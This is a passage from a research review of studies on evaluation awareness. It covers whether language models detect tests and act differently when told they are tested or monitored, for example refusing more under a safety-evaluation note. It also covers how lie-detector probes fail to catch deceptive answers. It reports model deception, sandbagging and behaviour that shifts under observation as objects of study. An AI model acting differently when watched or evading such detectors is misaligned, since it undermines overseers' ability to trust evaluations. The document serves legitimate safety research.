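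Noël's result shows that Nguyen and colleagues' baselines were too weak to rule out surface cues. Length and special characters barely separate the two groups, but vocabulary separates them almost perfectly. The result does not show that counting words beats the probes, because Noël's classifier learned from the SAD labels and the probes did not.

Noël also measured how well a direction with no relevant content could do. Noël kept Manek's question pairs but chose at random, for each pair, which answer to subtract from which, so the average no longer represented "yes, this is a test" as opposed to "no". A researcher who picks the best of many layers, and counts an AUROC of 0.3 as equal to 0.7, will still find some apparent signal in such a direction. Across four Qwen 2.5 models and two prompt formats, the scrambled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published AUROCs' distance from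 0.5. One of the four published values exceeded its scrambled counterparts by at least two standard deviations with the first format, and two others did with the second, but none did with both.

The wording used to build a probe also strongly affects its results. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then built a probe direction from each of the 36 combinations, keeping the tasks the same. Across the four Qwen models, the correlation between probe score and model size was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends mostly held up when Noël calculated them on separate halves of the scoring prompts, so they are not just noise from the choice of prompts.

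Noël attributes the disagreement between Chaudhary and Manek to wording. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, since both say they used the same 203 question pairs, originally from Nguyen and colleagues. They studied different models and may have processed the prompts differently. Chaudhary and colleagues' result still holds in Noël's reanalysis, where correcting for the choice of the best layer lowers the correlation from 0.60 to 0.56. But nobody has checked whether the result would hold with different wording.

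Heidari and colleagues did not use the SAD prompts for their scores, but they acknowledge that their benchmark and user prompts differ in topic, style and length. They think the probe is unlikely to depend on these differences because the 16 pairs used to build it were matched on them. Matching helps but does not rule this out, because a model may associate the words "AI evaluator" with exam-like text, and a direction built from those words would then respond to exam-like text too.

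One of their own results points to this kind of problem. When they averaged the probe's score over all of a prompt's tokens, the middle layers of the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model separated tests from real use, but which of the two scored higher depended on the benchmark. A threshold set on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, classified MASK prompts the wrong way round. A direction that represented a prompt's purpose should not reverse between benchmarks.

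### Four groups of prompts

Devbunova's comparison of exam questions with ShareGPT messages covered only two of the four possible combinations of format and purpose. For the third, tests in a casual format, she used the first turns of conversations in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue. Existing datasets contain almost no examples of the fourth, real use in a benchmark format, so she had the language model DeepSeek-V3 create some from the ShareGPT messages.

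DeepSeek-V3 first sorted each message by whether it fitted the style of MMLU, ARC or GSM8K, and Devbunova set aside those that fitted none. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the rest in the matching style. For an MMLU-style question, it had to give exactly four options, keep the original task, and not mark the right answer or mention an evaluation.

Some of the rewrites contained an "Answer:" field that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in. The standard probe, trained only on exam questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten prompts as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. The probe used activations from the last token of each prompt, so a filled-in answer at the end may well have made a prompt look less like the unanswered questions in its training data. The result depends quite heavily on how clean the rewrites are.

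The table shows the share of each group that two probes classified as tests, using activations from layer 24. One is the standard probe, and Devbunova trained the other on all four groups.

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First turns from MuTual | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
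| ShareGPT messages | Real use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe is about 99% accurate on the two usual groups and less than 3% accurate on the two mismatched groups. If all four groups count equally, its accuracy is (98.8 + 0 + 100 + 5.5)/4, or about 51%. Devbunova does not report this average, but it is useful because a rule that used only format would get exactly 50%. If unfamiliar prompts had merely made the probe's predictions unreliable, its accuracy on the mismatched groups would be much higher.

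Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic tone without giving them a benchmark layout. The standard probe classified almost none of the rewritten messages as tests, so it was not responding to formality. Results were similar at the other layers she reports. Together with the matching on length, this is strong evidence that the standard probe relied on layout.

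It is less clear evidence that the probe made mistakes. A rewritten prompt is labeled "real use" because of where the original message came from, but no user ever sent the version with four lettered options. A person shown that version would probably call it an exam question too. Similarly, a first turn from MuTual appears without the rest of the dialogue or the question that made it a test item. If nothing in the remaining text indicates a test, it is sensible to call it ordinary conversation. Devbunova describes this group as an approximation but does not draw this conclusion.

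The problem affects any score on the crossed set. If the MuTual turns look like chat and the rewritten messages look like exams, even a reader who judges purpose perfectly whenever the text gives any evidence of it will label the prompts exactly as a crude layout detector would. Both will score about 50%. A low score on such a set therefore does not distinguish a system that lacks evaluation awareness from one that has it but received no usable evidence.

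### What the retrained probe may have learned

The probe trained on all four groups is about 98% accurate, averaged equally over the groups. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the underlying concept of evaluation once format no longer predicts the label.

The source of the prompts could also explain these results. Every real-use prompt in the set is an original or rewritten ShareGPT message, and none of the evaluation prompts come from ShareGPT. A probe could classify every prompt correctly by detecting whether it came from ShareGPT, because the design separates purpose from format but not from source.

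Rewriting does not remove the traces of a prompt's source either. DeepSeek-V3 had to preserve each message's task, so the rewritten questions kept their subject matter. If ShareGPT users ask about different things than exam writers do, the topic still predicts the label. DeepSeek-V3's style may also reveal that the rewritten questions came from real use, since it did not write the genuine exam questions. Length may also be a cue, because the MuTual turns are shorter than the other prompts.

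The retrained probe's perfect score on the MuTual turns makes this explanation more likely. If those turns contain no sign of a test, a probe that detects evaluation purpose should have scored lower on them, and the retrained probe must have identified them by other features that distinguish MuTual from ShareGPT.

Devbunova tested the retrained probe on a random fifth of the prompts, which came from the same four groups as the rest. This checks that the probe hasn't just memorised individual prompts, but not that it hasn't just learned to recognise the four groups. A better test would train the probe on some sources and score it on others, such as casual test messages from a different benchmark and exam-like questions sent by real users.

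Her results on safety benchmarks come closest to such a test. She gave both probes 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. This is evidence against the retrained probe having learned a general concept of evaluation, but it is not decisive. A real user could also send a harmful request, so these prompts may not reveal their purpose any more than the MuTual turns do.

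The retrained probe still shows that the activations contain enough information to separate all four groups along one direction, so a lack of information does not explain the standard probe's failure. That information could concern purpose, topic, or a mixture of features that happens to fit these four collections.

### Thirty-seven models on transcripts and crossed prompts

Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to classify prompts, so their main results do not depend on a probe. They used the 500 chats from the 2025 transcript benchmark by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, then ran 32 of the models on a 5,733-prompt version of Devbunova's crossed set.

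On the chats, 24 of the 37 models did significantly better than chance. The best was Qwen3-14B, with an AUROC of 0.714, while models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to 0.5. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the AUROC by only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, raised it by between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering hardly changed their scores.

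On the crossed set, the highest AUROC was 0.622, and several models that had done fairly well on the chats fell to around chance:

| Model | Chats | Crossed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3 4B, without reasoning | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

The drop from 0.714 to 0.622 is between the best scores of two different models. The lower score came from Gemma 3 1B Instruct, which has only a billion parameters. The rows of the table are more informative because each follows a single model. When Nayan and colleagues looked at groups of prompts separately, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were right on more than 90% of the tests in a benchmark format but on almost none of the real-use prompts in that format. These two models seem to have classified nearly every prompt in a benchmark format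 as a test.

This matches the behaviour of Devbunova's standard probe. But that probe was her own classifier, so its reliance on layout was only weak evidence about Llama. Here the models gave the answers themselves, which suggests that some open models do judge by format when asked whether a prompt is a test.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret. The chats are whole conversations, whereas many of the crossed prompts are a single message, so the models had less text to judge from as well as less reliable formatting. The crossed prompts also keep the doubtful labels from Devbunova's set. Nayan and colleagues report a human score of 0.819 on the chats but none on the crossed prompts. If people also scored about 0.5 there, the labels would be the problem, but if they scored 0.8, the models would be missing information that is in the text.

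The mix of formats also affects the score, as the mix of chats and agentic transcripts did in *EvalDetectBench*. A detector that uses only layout gets an AUROC of 0.5 only when the benchmark format is equally common among tests and real-use prompts. If 40% of tests and 60% of real-use prompts had that format, it would score 0.40. Nayan and colleagues say their set has unequal numbers of tests and real-use prompts but don't give the number for each combination of format and purpose, so a score slightly above or below 0.5 could reflect the mix of formats.

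Phi-4-mini-instruct scored 0.329, further from chance than the best model's 0.622, so it apparently detected some difference between the groups but ranked them the wrong way round. A high score on this set could also come from a feature unrelated to purpose, which may be why a one-billion-parameter model came first.

### Rewritten prompts and a probe that survives them

Nayan and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the SAD prompts would alter the models' answers. In the mildest version, a language model chose the best of three neutral paraphrases of each prompt. Accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on average. The drop was significant in 13 of 36 models, though some models improved. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning should not affect a judgement based on meaning, so at least some of these models were responding to particular wordings.

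Other versions left the original prompt intact and added text to it. The table shows what happened to Gemma 2 9B Instruct and to a probe that the researchers trained on its activations for the unmodified prompts:

| Text added to every prompt | Model's accuracy | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| A request for a structured answer, with a warning that the reasoning will be evaluated | 51.0% | 0.983 |
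| A statement that the AI is undergoing testing | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| The same statement, with a warning that training may change the AI's values | 33.8% | 0.991 |

Nayan and colleagues conclude that the changes disrupted the model's answers but left its internal representation of evaluation in place. Both claims are open to question.

Accuracy may have fallen partly because the model read the new text correctly. After the researchers added a statement to every prompt that the AI was undergoing testing, the share of prompts that the model classified as tests rose by 42 percentage points. Its accuracy rose by 27.5 points on prompts labelled as tests and fell by 57 points on prompts labelled as deployment. The researchers had not changed the labels, so a model that believed the statement would be marked wrong on every prompt labelled as deployment, which was half of the total.

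The probe could also have stayed above 0.98 by using only vocabulary information in the activations, because adding the same sentence to every prompt does not remove the words that already distinguished the two groups. Noël could separate the original SAD prompts with an AUROC of 0.993 from word counts alone, and adding a sentence to all of them would hardly affect such a classifier. The neutral paraphrases would be a better test because they change the words, but the published table of the probe's scores omits them and covers only this one model.

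Nayan and colleagues avoided this difficulty in another analysis. They built directions for ten Gemma models from question pairs, as Nguyen and colleagues had done, and applied them to the crossed prompts. These directions had never been fitted to the four groups, so they could not have learned to distinguish the sources. Their best AUROCs ranged from 0.631 to 0.752, all higher than any model's own answers achieved on that set.

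This is better evidence than the 0.98 for a signal that does not depend on format, but it comes from choosing the best of 25 or more layers. Averaged over all layers, the same models' AUROCs ranged from 0.459 to 0.601. Noël found that scrambled directions could reach 0.65 to 0.72 when a researcher chose the best layer, although that was with other models and on the SAD prompts. The best layer was also the same for the SAD prompts and the crossed prompts in only two of the ten models, and in Gemma 3 12B Instruct it moved from layer 16 to layer 47. If the directions were detecting one stable representation of being tested, one would expect the best layer to be roughly the same for both sets of prompts.

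### Changing the activations

A probe's score cannot show that a model uses the information the probe detects. Heidari and colleagues therefore added their probe direction to models' activations while the models wrote, a technique called steering. In three of the four models they steered, pushing towards the "evaluator" side raised the average rating for mentioning evaluation by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on the 0-to-3 scale. In the fourth, the effect was irregular and many outputs were empty.

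Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at three layers at once. Steering one way along a learned direction lowered the model's AUROC on the chats from 0.676 to 0.552, while steering along a random direction at the same strength gave 0.685. They take this as evidence that the learned direction has a specific causal role. When they steered the opposite way, however, the learned direction gave 0.601 and the random one gave 0.608, so only one of the two comparisons supports their claim that random directions had no effect.

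Steering shows that a direction can influence what a model writes, which a probe cannot show, but it does not establish what the direction represents. A direction representing "this looks like an exam question" might also lead a model to talk about tests, and changing it might make the model worse at telling tests from real use.

### Weak correlations between the measures

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models. The only significant correlation among the 15 pairs of measures was between a model's score on the chats and how little its behaviour changed when researchers reframed harmful requests. The AUROC on chats correlated at −0.18 with the AUROC on crossed prompts and at −0.11 with the best probe score on the SAD prompts. The correlation between the crossed-prompt AUROC and the probe score was 0.02.

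They conclude that evaluation awareness consists of at least three capabilities that are only weakly connected. That may be true, and it would explain why a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. It would also be a good reason not to rely on a single score for a capability of concern.

But weak correlations can also come from poor measurements. Noël estimated how reliably a probe built from one wording ranks models, on a scale from 0 (the ranking is all error) to 1 (the ranking would be the same with any wording and any sample of prompts). For the four Qwen 2.5 models, the figure was 0.018. In measurement theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot be expected to exceed the square root of its reliability, which here is about 0.13. Even a perfect link between the underlying abilities would therefore appear as a correlation of about 0.13 or less.

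Noël's figure comes from a few models, and the estimates ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across three families. Even with the highest estimate, the correlation could not exceed about 0.51, and errors in the other measure would lower that limit further. With around 35 models, a correlation must reach about 0.33 to be significant. Nayan and colleagues could therefore have missed a fairly strong relationship in their probe results, and the doubtful labels on the crossed prompts could have hidden one too. The chats and the reframed requests did correlate, so at least those two measures were reliable enough to reveal a link.

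## Experiments that change only the signs of testing

Most of the measures that Nayan and colleagues compared concern what a model can detect, while the reframed requests concern what it does. A model could recognise every test and still behave the same way. It could also become more cautious whenever a prompt mentions a grader, without having worked out anything about its situation. A detection score can't distinguish these possibilities, even if it reflects more than the prompt format that Devbunova found her standard probe was picking up.

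In a matched experiment, researchers give a model the same tasks twice and change only the wording that suggests a test or real use. For example, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model, 199 harmful requests in English, with and without a note that the conversation was a safety test. With the note, the model refused every request it refused without the note, plus 32 more, so its refusal rate rose by 16.1 percentage points (32/199). If the note had made no difference, about half of the 32 changes should have gone the other way, and all 32 would almost never go the same way by chance.

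Since the requests were identical, the note must have caused the difference. The result doesn't show how it did so.

### Requests framed as real, hypothetical or graded

Nayan and colleagues ran two matched experiments. In the first, they gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as real or as hypothetical. The model clearly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. Compliance barely rose, from 11.2% to 11.4%, and most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. Over 70% of answers were ambiguous under both framings, so these categories describe the model's behavior poorly.

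A model might also be less cautious in a hypothetical situation because nobody would be harmed, rather than because it thinks it is being tested. The model's written reasoning fits the first explanation better. It contained signs of thinking about a hypothetical in 23.3% of the hypothetical versions, up from 12.0%, but signs of evaluation awareness in only 3.9%, up from 1.7%.

The second experiment used harmful requests from HarmBench and 35 models. With four framings to compare with the original prompt, there were 140 comparisons. When GPT-5.4 nano classified the answers, 21 of the 140 differences were statistically significant. When a keyword rule classified them, only one was. The table shows average compliance under each method:

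| Framing | Language-model judge | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| Academic | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| A grader will assess the answer | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| "Structured deception" | 18.1% | 19.6% |

The two methods agree on the original prompts but differ by 4 to 5 points on those framed as real or graded. A keyword rule would probably miss cases where a model avoids helping without using a standard refusal phrase. A language-model judge can make errors too, especially if its input includes the framing and this biases it toward rating the answer as more cautious.

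The real and graded framings give a model opposite information about its situation, so comparing them is the best test of whether evaluation changes behaviour. Average compliance was only one point higher under the graded framing. Both framings lowered compliance by about 5 points relative to the original prompt, perhaps because both made the request seem more serious. Individual models sometimes changed far more. Qwen2 7B's compliance rose by 30 points under one framing, and another model's fell by 44.

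Nayan and colleagues also ran a control with 120 harmless prompts, where the average difference was 0.14 percentage points and the largest was 0.83, or one prompt. They conclude that framing caused the larger differences on harmful requests. But the control compared identical prompts, so it shows only that repeating the experiment adds little noise. Testing whether any added text would change the results would require adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

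The link between recognising test chats and resisting reframed requests was strong, and controlling for model size barely weakened it (the correlation went from −0.79 to −0.77). This seems to be evidence against the idea that recognising tests makes models behave differently. However, a model that already recognised HarmBench requests as tests would learn nothing new from a sentence about a grader, so its behaviour might change little for that reason.

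### Safety-test notes in six languages

Garg and colleagues separated being tested from being monitored more carefully. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, each with one of four notes or none. The table shows how many percentage points each note added to the refusal rate, compared with no note:

| Note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
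|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety evaluation, and unsafe answers count as failures | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| A machine-style tag labelling the session a red-team safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A safety team logs and reviews answers for compliance with usage policies | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Answers are logged for service quality and product improvement | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The explicit note raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, significantly in 23. Based on the published rates, the average refusal rate rose from about 75.5% to 89.2%, so the share of harmful requests the models did not refuse fell by more than half. The rise was 14.4 percentage points in the Indic languages and 10.6 in English.

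These results hold with more than one judge. The main judge, which did not see the notes, and a second model labelled the same 7,200 answers. The explicit note added 16.2 points by the main judge's labels and 13.7 by the second judge's. The effect of plain logging is less certain, at 0.7 points by the second judge's labels, with an interval from −2.0 to 3.6.

The explicit note tells the model both that it is being tested and which answers will count against it. A model that followed the implied instruction would refuse more often, just as it would if a user asked it to be careful. The tag labels the session as a safety evaluation without mentioning failures, and its effect was about a third smaller than the note's. Garg and colleagues describe the tag as giving the same information, but the missing warning could explain part of the gap, as could the tag's technical form or the fact that it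 stayed in English whatever the language of the test.

The closest comparison is between the two notes about logging, which differ in who reads the answers and why. Mentioning the safety team raised refusals by 4.6 points (3.6 to 5.7) over plain logging, and refusals rose in all 24 combinations. This is good evidence that models respond to the kind of oversight they are told about, but weaker evidence that they respond to being tested. A company could also review real conversations for policy violations this way, and mentioning usage policies may itself remind a model to follow them.

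The models also refused harmless requests more often. The increase looks small in percentage points, partly because the models rarely refused such requests before, but the odds of refusal rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.0, depending on the model, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for harmful requests. For Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, the two factors were close (2.0 and 2.4), and Garg and colleagues describe its response as generalised caution.

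Ordinary safety benchmarks rarely include a statement that the model is being tested, so the 13.8 points do not measure how much those benchmarks overstate a model's safety. The condition without a note also did not include a statement that the user was real, so the models may have suspected a test in both conditions.

### Exam wording and requests to show work

A framing can also contain an explicit instruction. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B maths problems with either exam-style or everyday wording. With the exam wording, the model's reasoning was about 300 to 360 characters longer, and the share of replies that contained only the answer fell by 40 to 42 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 2 points at the medium reasoning setting and 12 at the high one. With 50 runs per condition, that is one and six more correct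 answers.

The exam prompts asked the model to show its steps, and the everyday ones asked for the answer alone. A model that followed both instructions would produce longer reasoning and fewer answer-only replies under the exam wording, even if it could not recognise a test. Ahmed and colleagues interpret the pattern as evaluation awareness, but the design can't distinguish that from instruction-following.

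In another scenario, the model had to fix short pieces of code and return only a marked block containing the repair. At the high reasoning setting, the exam wording increased the share of replies with the right layout by 26 percentage points but did not change how many contained the expected fix. There were only 19 items per condition, but the comparison is useful because both versions asked for the same output. It suggests that a grader who rewarded layout would overestimate the model's skill. With exam-style headers in Urdu, the model solved two more of 24 maths problems at the medium setting and three fewer at the high one, differences that could easily be chance.

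### Rewriting a test prompt as an ordinary request

Other researchers have avoided mentioning tests and tried to remove the signs of one. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) started with 371 role-play prompts that gave the model a character with a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five more natural versions of each. The researchers then kept the version that scored as most like real use on Nguyen and colleagues' probe. Six models answered both versions, and a language model classified the answers. These are the counts in the latest version of the paper, from December 2025:

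| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54 → 73 | 234 → 147 | 82 → 150 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 24 → 141 | 205 → 97 | 142 → 133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 → 72 | 336 → 204 | 12 → 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21 → 50 | 342 → 258 | 7 → 62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49 → 54 | 291 → 281 | 31 → 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 → 83 | 350 → 204 | 0 → 83 |

On average, deceptive answers fell by 25.5 percentage points, while honest ones rose by 12.6 and refusals by 12.8. Deception fell by about 39 points for Llama and about 36 for Gemini, more than the fall of about 29 for Claude, which the abstract describes as the largest.

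The models therefore behaved better when the prompts looked less like tests. Xiong and colleagues call benchmark scores "optimistic upper bounds", but their results suggest the opposite for these prompts.

The rewriting probably changed what the prompts ask the model to do, as well as the signs of testing. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and a manager asks what happened. A made-up excuse is a reasonable way to play that part. In the rewritten version, a user who missed a deadline asks the model what to tell their manager. The model is giving advice as itself, and recommending honesty is a natural response. Another rewrite turns a colleague's question about a co-worker into an explicit request for help damaging her reputation, which a model has more reason to refuse.

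The rewriting also had only a modest effect on the probe. The share of prompts it classified as real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, so it still classified almost three quarters of the rewritten prompts as tests. Xiong and colleagues argue that stronger rewriting would have changed behaviour more. That may be true, but if the change from role-play to advice caused most of the difference, further reducing the signs of testing might add little. When they changed the prompts at random as a control, the probe's scores hardly moved. This shows that their selection procedure affected the probe, but not that evaluation awareness caused the changes in the answers.

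The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. The paper's first version reported that deception fell by 12.4 points on average, about half the later figure. Claude's refusals rose by 21 points in that version but fell slightly in the latest one.

### What a model believes after reading the framing

All of these experiments change the wording of a prompt, while the question of interest is about what the model takes its situation to be. A simple model separates the two. Let p₁ be the share of prompts that a model takes to be tests when told that they are, and p₀ the share when told that they are real use. Let e be the change in its refusal rate when it takes a prompt to be a test, and d any effect that the wording has in another way, for instance as an instruction. The measured difference is then

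difference = e(p₁ − p₀) + d

Suppose that taking a prompt to be a test raises a model's refusal rate by 20 percentage points, and that the framing has no other effect. If the model takes 90% of prompts to be tests under one framing (p₁) and 40% under the other (p₀), the experiment will show a difference of only 10 points. It would show the same difference if the model's beliefs had no effect and the wording alone added 10 points. A matched experiment measures the combined effect of beliefs and wording, so an evaluator has to measure p₁ and p₀ separately and use framings that give the same instructions.

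The value of p₀ can be well above zero. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told several models in the system prompt that they were deployed, then asked whether the interaction was an evaluation. The models still called it an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and the style of the prompt. Asking may itself have raised suspicion. These answers were also correct, because the researchers were running an experiment.

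Baek and colleagues attached programming questions to paragraphs that GPT-5 wrote in the style of either AI researchers, with technical vocabulary and citations, or ordinary users. Although the paragraphs didn't mention a test, the research style raised the rate of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points. A safety experiment could use such cues to suggest a test without telling the model which answers count as failures, but technical writing might affect behaviour for other reasons.

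In three pairs of models, the version that reasons before answering was 9 to 31 points more likely to call a supposedly real interaction an evaluation. Garg and colleagues turned reasoning off in the models that supported it, so their results may not apply to models that use it.

Baek and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a tendency to give people what they seem to want, could explain some behaviour that others attribute to strategic deception. A sycophantic model would refuse more often after learning that graders penalise unsafe answers, without hiding any goal of its own. As evidence, they report that four models became better at distinguishing researchers' writing from ordinary writing after training on sycophantic answers, significantly so in three cases. This links sycophancy to recognising researchers' writing, but it doesn't show that sycophancy causes the changes in refusals. Baek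 and colleagues say that their results do not rule out strategic deception.

The effects may also run in different directions because they depend on the purpose a model attributes to the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. When the model described a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions, its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries. Zhuang and Aranguri then inserted statements of each kind into reasoning that had not mentioned testing, and 10 of the 11 statements changed compliance in the expected direction.

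A near-zero average could therefore hide large effects. Suppose a model complies with 50% of requests when it doesn't suspect a test, 65% when it suspects a test of ability and 35% when it suspects a test of safety. If a framing led it to suspect each kind of test equally often, its average compliance would still be 50%, and the experiment would seem to show that recognising tests makes no difference.

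## Lie detectors tested on matched and reversed cases

The purpose of a prompt may not be evident from its text, which makes many results on evaluation awareness hard to interpret. Simple factual questions are easier to work with because researchers can check whether an answer is true and then change the circumstances in which a model gives it. Several groups have used such questions to test lie detectors.

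### How researchers train the probes

Many lie detectors are linear probes, and training one requires activations from honest and dishonest replies. The easiest way to get them is to instruct the model to be honest or dishonest. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a well-known recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025:

1. Take a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
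2. Insert it as the model's reply after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and again after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at each token except the last five, so that the statement has not yet turned out to be true or false.
4. Train a classifier to predict which instruction came first.

The reply is the same in both versions, so the probe can't learn from its wording. The probe is meant to detect an intention to deceive. But the instruction always matches the label, so a probe that detected only the word "deceptive" earlier in the conversation would fit the training data perfectly.

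Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the second result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average over tokens. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on a role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2%, but it doesn't affect the AUROCs.

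The AUROCs were lower on a smaller model. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten datasets, with 0.518 on deliberate underperformance.

They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent. But the two groups of training examples differ only in their instructions, so the performance of a probe that detected only the wording would presumably depend on the instructions just as much.

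### The same answers under one prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on false answers that models gave in character. Of the 15 personas, five were contemporary (such as a flat-earther), five fictional (such as a Harry Potter wizard) and five historical (such as a medieval physician). Each persona had about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. The system prompt described the persona but not its beliefs about the questions.

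Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered each question in one sentence, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona. A language model checked that the assistant's answer was correct and that the persona's answer clearly contradicted it, and one of the researchers then reviewed the results. The 1,486 questions that passed for all three models produced 8,916 responses. These checks removed hedged answers, so the remaining false ones are all blatant, and a detector might do worse on evasive lies.

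Most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama when each answer kept its original prompt. Because that prompt gave away the label, the researchers then placed both answers to each question after the persona's prompt, as if the model had given both in character. As a control, they also placed both after the ordinary assistant prompt. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama:

| What separated honest from dishonest training examples | Original prompts | Persona prompt for both | Assistant prompt for both |
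|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| Role-play scenes with honest or deceptive replies | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Instruction to be honest or to lie, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| Two different replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| True or false statement in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
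| True or false statement on its own | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 |

The score for Goldowsky-Dill's recipe (first row) fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Cooney and colleagues developed the "Did you lie?" probe, which uses the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to that follow-up question. Its score fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

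The two probes that did best under the shared persona prompt were trained on examples in which the prompt did not predict the label. This suggests that the others learned to rely partly on the instruction. But the training examples don't fully explain the results, because the probe in the second row was trained on almost the same examples as the one in the first and still scored 0.824 (though on Gemma 3 its score fell from 0.982 to 0.201).

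The last two columns use the same answers and labels and differ only in the prompt before the answers. Changing the prompt lowered the "Did you lie?" probe's score from 0.991 to 0.328. In both columns, the model had written half of the answers under a different prompt from the one shown, so that mismatch alone can't explain the drop.

Using the same persona prompt for both answers removes one cue but reverses others. Under the original prompts, the model assigned the true answer a higher probability than the false one in 83.1% of pairs, so a detector that picked the likelier answer would have been right that often. Under a flat-earther's prompt, the true answer is the less likely one, and giving it breaks the instruction to play the part.

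### Truth against another cue

Von Klinski and colleagues built three sets of simple questions to learn which cues the probes use. In each set, one cue always conflicts with the truth.

- **Likelihood:** The conversation is a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer. After many rounds of mostly wrong answers, another wrong answer is far more likely than a right one.
- **Persona belief:** The prompt introduces Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
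- **Compliance:** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and a false one as [11].

The table shows the AUROCs for four of the earlier probes on Llama, along with a new probe that the researchers trained to avoid these cues:

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
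| "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Two replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True or false statement in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the compliance set except the one built from "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956. That probe had ranked most of the original persona answers the wrong way round, so it probably responds to compliance in the opposite direction.

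As in the two-feature example, a score far below 0.5 shows that a probe relies on the reversed cue but doesn't measure the signal that remains. The probe trained on two replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on the compliance set, the lowest of all, but 0.901 on the personas under a shared prompt, where the true answers also go against the instruction. It may respond to broken formatting rules but not to broken character, or it may respond to both, with a response to truth that is only strong enough to outweigh the one to broken character.

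To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator could add true answers in the right brackets and false ones in the wrong brackets.

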